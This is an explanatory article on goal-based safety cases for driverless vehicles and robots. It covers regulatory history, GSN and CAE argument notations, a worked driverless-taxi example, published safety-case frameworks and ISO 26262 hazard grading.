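# Goal-based safety cases for autonomous vehicles and robots, and their relation to functional-safety standards

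## What a safety case is and why driverless machines need one

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain first required safety cases for nuclear plants, and later for offshore platforms and railways. Developers of driverless cars and autonomous robots have adopted them because the engineering standards they inherited deal mainly with faults and often assume that a person can step in. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body for vehicle rules, approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The manufacturer's safety case is central to these regulations.

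A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a leaking brake line or a camera dazzled by low sun. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Every moving vehicle carries some risk, so the developer claims only that the vehicle is "acceptably" safe and has to state what that means. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) that "the loss rate is acceptably low, but it's not going to be zero".

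The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses that definition in its review of six British industries and explains what it requires. The developer must show that it has identified the risks, put controls in place, and set up a way to check, year after year, whether the controls still work. Assessors, who are usually independent, then examine and challenge the reasoning.

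According to Sujan and colleagues, some people in the car industry treat the safety case as a repository for the documents that a safety process produces, while others insist on the argument that connects those documents to the claim. For example, a company might have a report of 10,000 successful stops in front of a dummy pedestrian on a test track. The report is evidence, but it supports no claim about a city street until somebody argues that the dummy, the light and the speeds on the track resemble what the vehicle will encounter there. A safety case also holds only for its stated context, so a good one for a delivery robot in a warehouse full of trained staff does not cover the same robot on a pavement with toddlers.

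### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an authority that wants to stop people falling off a cliff. Under a prescriptive rule, the landowner must put up a one-metre-high rail along the edge. Under a goal-based rule, the landowner must prevent falls and show that this has been achieved, but can choose how to do it.

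For a car, a prescriptive rule might fix a braking distance, say 70 metres from 100 km/h on a dry, level road. A test engineer can check compliance in an afternoon. The goal-based counterpart would be to show that the vehicle stops in time for what it may meet, which depends on detection as well as braking. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a driverless shuttle travels at 50 km/h, needs half a second to detect a pedestrian and apply the brakes, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. It covers about 7 metres before braking begins and another 16 while braking, for a total of 23. If its sensors pick out the pedestrian at 40 metres, it stops with about 17 metres to spare.

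In heavy rain the same sensors might detect the pedestrian from only 20 metres away, and on the wet road the shuttle might slow at only 4 metres per second squared, so it would need 31 metres to stop. The shuttle would hit the pedestrian even though every component was working and it had passed its braking test. The developer could make the shuttle slow to 30 km/h in such rain, so that it stops in about 13 metres, fit better sensors, or keep the shuttle in the depot until the weather clears. Under a goal-based rule, the developer chooses the remedy and has to produce evidence that it works.

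Penny and colleagues traced Britain's move towards goal-based regulation to two official reports, by Robens in 1972 and Cullen in 1990, which described defects in prescriptive rules. Under such rules, a company meets its legal duty by doing what they list. If an accident still happens, the fault appears to lie with the rules and the people who wrote them, although the law makes the company responsible for safety. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they suit new designs badly and can even create dangers in an innovative industry. They reflect best practice only as it stood when they were written.

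Driverless vehicles illustrate the problem with fast-changing designs. Many developers built their systems from separate modules for perceiving the road and planning a path. Others now use a single "end-to-end" AI model for everything from perception to decision. A detailed technical rule for the modular design would have fitted the newer one poorly. In October 2026 Japan was still proposing to a UN working group how to begin identifying the issues that end-to-end systems raise, according to the document register of GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

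The freedom to choose how to show that a system is safe creates difficulties, many of them for regulators. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had poorly defined criteria for accepting a safety case. Judging a safety case also takes expertise that checking a braking distance does not, and an understaffed authority struggles to build up that expertise because every case brings its own arguments and evidence.

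Most regimes mix the two approaches, as the UK government's study *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* observes. Even a safety-case regime is prescriptive in a narrow sense, since the company must write a safety case and follow certain rules about its content. Wilkinson, in a review of a paper by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, accepts this but points out that the company still supplies the substance and the arguments, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

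The new UN rules are similarly mixed. They require manufacturers to fit a device that records safety-relevant data, but they prescribe no fixed set of test procedures for the driving itself. The manufacturer must instead use a documented safety case and a safety management system (the organisation's own processes for finding and controlling risk) to show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the World Forum in March 2026 that they rely more on these elements, and on monitoring in service, than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). One of the two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the United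 Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, the countries bound by the underlying agreement have six months to object, and more than a fifth of them must do so to block it.

### What the driver used to do

A company that sells an ordinary car can leave much of its safety to the driver. The driver handles what engineers call the dynamic driving task, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides into steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or gestures. Braking for an emerging hazard happens within milliseconds, while choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic takes seconds.

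An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Crash avoidance is therefore part of its function, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats it that way. In an ordinary car, automatic emergency braking is an extra layer behind a driver who is already trying not to hit anything.

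Drivers also do things that no specification lists. When the brakes fade, a driver shifts to a lower gear and steers toward the verge. Drivers slow down in fog because they know they cannot see. They notice a smell of burning, make eye contact with a pedestrian, or decide that the road is too icy to set out at all. EU law's definition of the driving task does not cover that last decision, because it excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination. The safety case still has to show who or what makes it.

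Operators of other machines played a similar part. The standards body UL wrote UL 4600 for judging the safety of autonomous products, including mining and agricultural machines as well as self-driving cars. In it, UL says that traditional safety practice has to change, partly because no human operator is there to act when a fault occurs. A person may still be in the vehicle or in a control room, but does not replace the driver. Under the EU regulation, an on-board or remote operator may ask the system to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while the vehicle stands still, but may not drive.

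Developers make up for the missing driver partly by restricting where and when the machine works. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speed and time of day, that they designed the system for. The shuttle's ODD might be a dozen mapped streets at up to 50 km/h, without heavy rain. A narrow domain gives the developer less to prove about driving, but the system then has to recognise when the rain has become heavy and respond to it.

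When something goes wrong, a driverless vehicle should often stop. The EU regulation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. UN texts call it a "mitigated risk condition", which is probably more accurate, because a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane is stable but still in danger. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the reasons a vehicle may enter this state: a collision, a fault, a shutdown ordered from outside, an exit from the ODD, or a user who fails to take over when the system hands back control. The paper leaves open how to define the condition and what must happen afterwards.

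Removing the driver also changes which hazards the developer has to answer for. Functional safety, the subject of the car industry's standard ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It covers a control unit that fails and leaves the shuttle without brakes, but not the shuttle's inability to see far enough in the rain. That was a functional insufficiency, a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has failed. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that ISO 26262 does not address such limits, which a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers, and that in automated driving the driver "is no longer the fallback safety mechanism". The developer therefore has to deal with poor visibility, which was largely the driver's problem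 when a person drove.

Both kinds of hazard involve "unreasonable risk", which EU law defines as an overall level of risk to the vehicle's occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

### From reactors and oil platforms to software and vehicles

Accidents did much to spread the safety case. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and with it the safety case. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations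 requiring this applied from 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Railways followed in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash, as privatisation was splitting one national railway among many companies. UK defence procurement made safety cases an essential part of its standard in 1996.

Software required a more explicit method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, credit researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard with developing structured ways to write safety arguments in the 1990s. Penny and colleagues describe one early use, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's draft rules for software in ground-based air traffic services. The provider had to make the software safe and also give the regulator explicit evidence of its safety. That evidence had to come from a known version of the program, so that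 nobody could support one release with tests of another. In the car industry, ISO 26262 created wide interest in safety cases, and UL 4600 followed in 2020 as the first standard dedicated to fully autonomous vehicles.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 seriously criticised how people had built and assessed safety cases. Sujan and colleagues use the defence sector's experience to describe how a safety case can become a paper exercise, in which staff neglect the aircraft while maintaining the argument.

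No one has shown that safety cases work better than the alternatives. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because it seems sensible to make safety reasoning explicit, and that there was no empirical evidence of an advantage beyond case studies and anecdote. Five years later, Habli and colleagues still judged the evidence poor, and stressed that the effect of any safety activity is hard to measure. The airborne side of civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate without requiring safety cases. The argument for using them in driverless vehicles rests largely on the lack of settled rules. Detailed rules work well where engineers already agree on what a good design contains, and the makers of automated driving systems have not yet agreed on that, so the comparison with aviation is weaker than it first appears.

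A company that wants to put a driverless vehicle on the road therefore has to build an argument that runs from "acceptably safe" down to individual test results, so that a sceptical assessor can check each step. It needs to know what the functional-safety standards and their newer companions contribute to that argument, and what they leave it to work out for itself. It also has to justify claims about performance when the failures that matter most are rare. Penny and colleagues wrote in 2001 that testing alone is convincing only for software that fails more often than about once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. The draft air-traffic rules therefore called for a second, independent argument for the most critical functions.

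## How a goal-based safety argument is built

The claim that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe is too broad to test directly. A safety case therefore breaks it into narrower claims, and those into narrower ones still, until a test report, an analysis or a record from the road can support each of the narrowest claims.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that links evidence to a claim, or a claim to its sub-claims. Engineers also use the word for the whole structure. Context specifies where and in what sense a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

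The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called such a rule a warrant. Suppose a taxi brakes in time for a child-sized dummy in all 600 night runs on a test track, and the company concludes that it will brake in time for children on city streets at night. The warrant is that a vehicle that brakes for the dummy will generally brake for a child. If the warrant is weak, the conclusion may be wrong even if the test report is accurate, so the warrant needs its own backing, such as measurements showing that the dummy reflects light and radar much as a child does. Toulmin also allowed for a qualifier, here the word "generally", and a rebuttal, such as a child half hidden by an umbrella. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater.

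### The Goal Structuring Notation

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a safety argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on Toulmin's work on argument. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the definition. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has six core elements, plus a diamond that marks unfinished work. The examples in the table are for an invented driverless taxi that serves a mapped city district.

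| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence | The taxi slows by at least 4 m/s² on a wet road |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author gets from a claim to its sub-claims | Argument over causes of harm |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Wet-road brake test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, or the scope of a claim | Map of the district, release 12 |
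| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The city keeps the street lamps at crossings working |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | A review of crash reports found no other kind of cause |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that still lacks support | Collisions that braking cannot prevent are rare enough |

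Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. A context or an assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, so the single oval about street lamps may apply to hundreds of claims. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The consultancy Adelard adds that an assumption can mark something another party is responsible for. The street lamps are an example, since the taxi company cannot repair them.

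Strategies and context are both easy to misuse. A strategy only describes a step in the argument, so SCSC's test is that a reader should be able to delete every strategy from the diagram without changing its logic. If a strategy reads "argument over the two independent braking systems", the word "independent" is a misplaced claim, and nothing underneath has to support it. Similarly, someone who attaches a failure analysis as context to a claim about failure rates has presented evidence as if it were a definition, and a reviewer may never ask whether the analysis is good enough.

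SCSC also warns against "leaps of faith". In its example, the author claims that an industrial press is acceptably safe and supports this by stating that a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. The author knows that the cage stops the machinery from trapping an operator's hands, but the diagram omits this. If a claim about trapped hands is added between the two statements, the reader can see what the cage is for and ask about the press's other hazards.

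Under the GSN rules, an author who draws two sub-claims beneath a claim asserts that they are sufficient to establish it, but in practice they seldom are. Wagner and Carlan (2024) note in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety arguments are usually inductive, meaning that true premises give some support to the conclusion without guaranteeing it. GSN lets the author address this gap by marking an arrow or element with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, and arguing separately why readers should trust that step or item. This "confidence argument" serves the same purpose as Toulmin's backing and leaves the main diagram for the reasoning about harm.

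### How Claims-Arguments-Evidence differs

Adelard's notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), uses three main symbols: an ellipse for a claim, a rounded box for an argument and a rectangle for evidence. CAE and GSN differ most in the middle element. A CAE argument is the rule that justifies the step, which makes it closer to Toulmin's warrant than a GSN strategy, which is an optional caption. A CAE author has to write down why the dummy results bear on real children, whereas a GSN author can connect the two with only an arrow. GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which CAE authors usually write into the claims or the accompanying text.

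The choice of notation probably matters less than how carefully people use it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, which belong to the same family of diagrams as CAE, as a simplified version of GSN. The international standard on the structure of assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), refers to both notations.

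### A driverless taxi at a pedestrian crossing

The invented taxi company wants to show that its taxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at the district's 212 crossings when driving itself. Three items of context make this claim precise: the map, the operational design domain (day and night, up to 50 km/h, no snow) and the acceptance criterion, which is the threshold that a claim about risk must meet. Without the criterion, each reader could interpret "unreasonable" differently.

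The company divides the claim by cause of harm. A component may fail, such as the brake controller. The taxi may not recognise a child in a dark coat even though every component works, which is a functional insufficiency. Staff may have refitted a camera two degrees out of line or loaded an outdated map. A teenager may tape over a sensor, or an attacker may break into the radio link. For each cause, the company makes a sub-claim that the cause does not create unreasonable risk.

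The division works only if every cause is covered by a branch, and some causes fall between two. Mud on a camera is a maintenance problem, but it may be dangerous only in low sun, which is a concern for the team that studies sensor limits. If that team assumes clean lenses, and the maintenance team assumes that the sensors can cope with some mud, nobody has dealt with a muddy lens in low sun. The branches also have to share the permitted risk. If each of four branches used the whole limit, the total risk would be four times what the criterion allows.

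In the branch on functional insufficiency, the company lists hazardous scenarios at the crossings. One is a child who steps out from behind a parked van at night. The claim for this scenario is that the taxi stops short of any child who comes into view at least 12 metres ahead. It has three sub-claims, each with its evidence:

- The taxi approaches crossings beside parking bays at no more than 25 km/h, according to speed records from 5,000 approaches.
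- It starts braking within half a second of the child coming into view, according to the 600 night runs with the dummy.
- It slows by at least 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, according to the vehicle manufacturer's brake tests.

At 25 km/h the taxi covers 3.5 metres in half a second and then needs another 6 metres to stop. The total is 9.5 metres, which leaves 2.5 metres to spare. The step from the three sub-claims to the claim is about as firm as any in a safety case because its warrant is simple physics.

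The step from the track to the street is much weaker. The test report directly supports only the claim that braking began in time in all 600 runs on that track with that dummy. The author should put this claim in its own box, so that the reader can see how much further the next one goes. Even on the track, 600 successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in 200. The claim about "any child" is therefore too strong, and the company has to replace it with a rate or find more evidence.

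The three sub-claims also don't cover a child who appears only 6 metres ahead. Even with the braking described, the taxi would hit that child at about 19 km/h. The company needs another claim about how often such collisions will happen and how severe the injuries will be. That claim should carry the hollow diamond until an analysis supports it. Alternatively, the company could make the taxi pass parked vans more slowly.

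Leaving out a context can make this branch unsound. Suppose the test track was as bright as an ordinary lit street, but nine of the 212 crossings lie beside an unlit park. If the argument does not state the track's lighting as context, "at night" covers those nine crossings too, and a reader has no reason to suspect that the evidence does not. The error affects every claim above. If the lighting is stated, an assessor can compare it with the city's records and find the nine crossings in an afternoon. The company can then test in the dark, slow the taxi further or route it around the park. If the city later starts dimming its lamps after midnight, the stated context also helps people see which claims no longer hold, although the taxi has not changed.

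Circular claims are harder to spot. Suppose the company adds evidence that its taxis have driven over the crossings 40,000 times and detected every child. This evidence depends on complete logs, and the company argues that the logs are complete because the taxi's detector logs every pedestrian. But a child the detector missed would not be in the log, so the claim that the detector misses no children rests on itself. SCSC forbids any chain by which a goal supports itself, directly or indirectly. A drawing tool can find a chain that returns to the same box, but it would not find this one because the claim is repeated in different words. Having people review footage from roadside cameras would break the circle.

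### Reusable argument patterns

The argument about the child behind the van can be reused, with changes, for an adult in a wheelchair or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the parts that change. In GSN, curly brackets mark each blank, as in "The taxi stops short of {type of pedestrian}", and a solid ball on an arrow means that the branch repeats once for every type. SCSC expects each pattern to come with a written description of its purpose, when it applies and what work remains after someone fills in the blanks.

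*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), consists largely of patterns and the work needed to complete them. It divides that work into eight stages, from defining where the system will operate to verifying the system. One pattern covers how engineers break a design into parts. At each level of the design, the safety-case author lists the safety requirements and, for each one, gives evidence that the design meets it, passes it down to the next level, or does both. For example, the taxi's half-second might become 0.2 seconds for the sensors and the software that interprets them, 0.1 for the decision and 0.2 for the brakes. The author must also show that the design choices at each level have not introduced new dangerous failures.

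Developers filling in the blanks have to judge how much detail to include. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, whose developers should list children and adults separately, rather than as "people", because they differ in ways that affect safety. Similarly, developers of an office robot who list only "doors" may overlook that some sensors cannot detect glass ones. With too much detail, however, there are soon more combinations than anyone can analyse.

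Arguments built from a pattern also inherit its mistakes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driverless trucks that run between depots on motorways and may not drive in heavy snow. The pattern for leaving the operational design domain had two sub-claims, that the truck measures the conditions correctly and that it recognises when they are no longer permitted. Both could be true of a truck that recognised heavy snow and kept driving. The example therefore adds a third sub-claim, that recognition triggers the manoeuvre that brings the truck to a minimal risk condition. Loba and colleagues point out that the pattern should be repaired as well as the individual argument, since other projects may be using the same pattern.

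Reuse is also difficult for more ordinary reasons. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) notes that writers cite large bundles of failure analysis as one item, pack complicated reasoning into a single strategy, and state contexts and assumptions that nobody can trace to the claims they affect. Someone who borrows such an argument cannot tell which parts depended on the original machine.

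Patterns are most useful early, while the design can still change. According to Loba and colleagues, many people in the car industry still write the argument last, to wrap up the project. An author who starts from finished reports tends to build the argument around whatever they show. The taxi company would then learn about its nine dark crossings only after it had bought its cameras. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method with a similar aim. It encourages developers and operators to think about when their system is not safe as well as why it is.

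### How published frameworks divide the top claim

A framework supplies the upper levels of the argument, and the company using it completes the rest. Wagner and Carlan say that Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. Uber ATG published its framework after an independent review by Edge Case Research, the Pittsburgh company where Wagner and Carlan worked. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, bought Uber ATG in 2021 and adopted the framework. Edge Case Research later published the top nine levels of its own framework, the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework.

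| Framework | What it divides the top claim by | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG, later Aurora | The situation the vehicle is in, plus the company behind it | Drives proficiently in normal operation; is fail-safe; withstands foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events; improves continuously; comes from a trustworthy enterprise |
| Open Autonomy | The kind of work that makes the vehicle safe | "Live It Right" (the organisation); "Engineer It Right" (the design); "Operate It Right" (the service) |
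| SACE | The boundary of the operating context | Safe inside it; safe outside it |

Suppose snow begins to fall while the taxi is carrying a passenger. Under SACE, this problem appears at the top level of the argument, because half of the argument concerns what happens outside the conditions the developers designed the system for. The company has to show that the taxi recognises when it is leaving those conditions, makes the transition safely and can keep risk low outside them. In the taxi company's own division by cause, snow would appear several levels down, among the limits of the sensors, where a hurried author might overlook it. In the Open Autonomy framework, the engineers would have to show that the taxi can stop safely, and the operations staff would have to show that they keep taxis in the depot when the forecast is bad.

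Aurora's division has the advantage of separating ordinary driving from the response to faults. A company with long experience of car electronics may have plenty of evidence about faults but little about whether the vehicle can predict what a pedestrian is about to do. With separate branches, strong evidence about faults cannot make up for weak evidence about ordinary driving. Aurora also gives the company's trustworthiness a separate branch, because an assessor can check only a fraction of the evidence and has to rely on the people who produced the rest.

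The Open Autonomy framework addresses a different problem, which is that a company has the least evidence from the road when it has to decide whether to launch. Wagner and Carlan propose basing that decision on a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from service and a sound safety culture, an approach they call "positive trust balance". For each hazard, the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that lead to it, and estimate how often each cause will occur. The company then uses feedback from service to check one of the two claims under "Operate It Right", which is that these estimates match what happens on the road. The taxi company might estimate that its detector is late in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If the fleet then records one in 2,000, the claim has failed and the company has to act, possibly by taking the taxis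 off the road.

Some of this trust concerns the company more than the vehicle. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process argument, that the organisation can build a safe vehicle, from a product argument, that this vehicle meets the criteria for acceptable risk. Wagner and Carlan say their published template focuses on processes. A company could complete much of it with audits and training records and still know little about how its vehicle responds to a child hidden behind a van. The branch on trust is therefore most useful as a reason to believe the other evidence, which it cannot adequately replace.

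Every framework also leaves something for the company to add. SACE relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe" and does not cover managing safety once the system is in service, so the taxi company's branch on operation and maintenance would need other guidance. The Open Autonomy framework did not yet cover cybersecurity when it was published in 2024. By contrast, the British organisation Zenzic made security one of the three main lines of argument in its framework for trials of automated vehicles, alongside the technical safety of the vehicle and the safety of the operation. This structure is close to the taxi company's division by cause.

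Wagner and Carlan conclude that their own framework covers the claims made in the frameworks of Aurora, Uber and the driverless-taxi company Waymo. They are not neutral judges, and almost any set of sensible claims would fit under headings as broad as design and operation. Loba, Salem and colleagues found that the published frameworks give no traceable reasons for their structure. They also found that Aurora's public version offers no evidence for its claims, so outsiders can see how Aurora divides its argument but cannot judge whether it holds. They derive their own structure from ten stated requirements, with separate parts for the vehicle, the development process, voluntary standards, the law, the context and the soundness of the argument itself. They concede that the structure of an argument is always partly subjective.

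A company may also have to connect its argument to another company's. Wagner and Carlan note that the automated driver is usually part of a larger vehicle with its own safety case, and they say each case should state its assumptions and guarantees. GSN represents such connections with an "away goal", which repeats a claim from another part of the argument and identifies where that claim is supported. The taxi company relies on the vehicle manufacturer for the claim about braking on wet roads. If the manufacturer guarantees this braking performance only for tyres with at least 3 millimetres of tread, the taxi company has to add a tyre check to the maintenance branch of its argument.

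## Hazards caused by faults

One branch of the invented taxi company's argument covers parts that fail, such as the brake controller. Most of the evidence for it comes from work under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. The vehicle manufacturer will already have done much of this work for the brakes, steering and power supply, but will have assumed that somebody is behind the wheel.

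### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software, to road vehicles. Under IEC 61508, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the failure rates that define these levels. For a function in continuous use, the limit is one failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and falls tenfold with each level, to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. A function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, has a limit on failures per use instead of per hour.

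ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the ASIL combines how much a function must reduce the risk with how dependably it must do so, which IEC 61508 treats separately. The combined grade has worked for driver-assistance systems, but the paper proposes separating the two again for automated driving because the technology is new.

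The first edition (2011) covered passenger cars, and the second, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles. The standard covers a fire only if an electrical or electronic malfunction directly caused it. Work on Part 3 of the third edition began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute. The consultancy Omnex (2026) expects the third edition to be published in the second quarter of 2028.

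Companies have a legal reason to follow ISO 26262, although it is not a law. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that a manufacturer in Germany can escape liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have avoided it with the technology of the time. Experts treat the standard as a fairly complete record of that technology.

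### How a hazard gets its grade

Engineers first define the "item", which is the function under analysis, such as braking, together with its limits and its connections to the rest of the vehicle. They then use guide words to work out systematically how it might malfunction. The brakes, for example, may act too little, too much, too late or not at all. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator, applies this method to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. It identifies five hazards, including too little steering correction and too much, and lists 48 driving situations that differ in speed, type of road, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians.

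Each combination of malfunction and situation gets three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0, a situation so unusual as to be incredible, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. The standard's guidance takes C1 to mean that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and C3 that fewer than 90 per cent could.

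The grade that results from the ratings determines how often the part is allowed to fail, but none of the ratings is an estimate of its actual failure rate.

Schildbach gives a simple rule for combining the ratings, which is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, gives "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. For hazards that can kill (S3), the rule gives these grades:

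| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

Suppose the taxi began as an ordinary car with an electric brake booster, and the booster's control unit fails at 50 km/h in city traffic, so normal braking is lost. A pedestrian hit at that speed may die, so the severity is S3. The car spends most of its operating time in city driving, which makes the exposure E4. The pedal still has a hydraulic connection to the brakes, and nearly every attentive driver can stop the car by pressing much harder. The manufacturer therefore rates controllability as C1. The three ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

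Now the taxi company removes the driver. The booster, the street and the pedestrian are the same, but nobody can press the pedal. Controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same failure gets ASIL D.

Becker and colleagues found the same jump in their lane-centring study. They graded an unexpected loss of steering assistance as B when an attentive driver was supervising, and as D when the vehicle drove itself or when the driver who was supposed to be supervising had stopped paying attention. In studies they cite, distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and up to about ten seconds to turn their attention back to the road. They graded too much steering correction as D in every case, presumably because even an attentive driver has little time to correct a sudden swerve.

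### What each grade requires

For hardware, the grade sets a limit on random failures, such as a chip that burns out. Schildbach gives the targets as 10 dangerous failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for both C and B. If the company runs 1,000 taxis for 5,000 hours a year each, boosters that just meet the target for B would fail dangerously about once every two years across the fleet, and boosters that just meet the target for D about once every 20 years. Schildbach argues that even these rates are generally too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but adds that systems developed under the standard are usually far more reliable than their targets require.

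The engineers must also show that the design can handle most of the faults that do occur. For ASIL D, at least 99 per cent of the hardware's total failure rate must come from faults that are harmless, that a safety mechanism catches, or that cannot cause the hazard alone. The figure for ASIL B is 90 per cent. A separate metric covers hidden faults, such as a backup circuit that failed months ago without anyone noticing.

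Software needs a different approach because it does not wear out. Its errors come from wrong requirements or coding mistakes and are present from the start. Running two independently written versions side by side helps less than one might expect, since separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. The standard therefore regulates how people write and test the software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in the first edition, each with a strength of recommendation that depends on the ASIL. For example, that edition highly recommended graceful degradation after an error for ASILs C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only for D. Developers also have to produce evidence for each software component as well as for the whole system, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle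 Software* (2026) stresses.

A company can skip this process for a component already proven in use, but for ASIL D, Schildbach gives the threshold as less than one incident per billion hours. The fleet of 1,000 taxis would need 200 years to drive a billion hours.

The grade also determines who may check the work. For ASIL C, the functional-safety assessor must come from a different team. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but can still work for the same company.

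Every requirement and every part that serves a safety goal inherits the goal's grade. The taxi company can therefore develop a new booster to ASIL D from the beginning, or use what ISO 26262 calls "ASIL decomposition". If two sufficiently independent braking channels can each stop the taxi, the company may develop each of them to ASIL B, but the pair must still meet the hardware failure target for ASIL D. Independence is usually the hard part to achieve, because two channels that share a fuse, a connector or a software library can fail together.

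### Stopping safely after a fault

A driver-assistance system can often respond to a fault by switching itself off. If lane centring fails, a warning sounds and the driver steers. Engineers call this design fail-safe, and Schildbach observes that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes it. But a driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so switching off its steering computer at 50 km/h would increase the danger. The taxi must keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere acceptable. This makes it "fail-operational", meaning that it keeps its essential functions after a first fault. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added guidance on fault tolerance, although that term covers much more than driverless vehicles.

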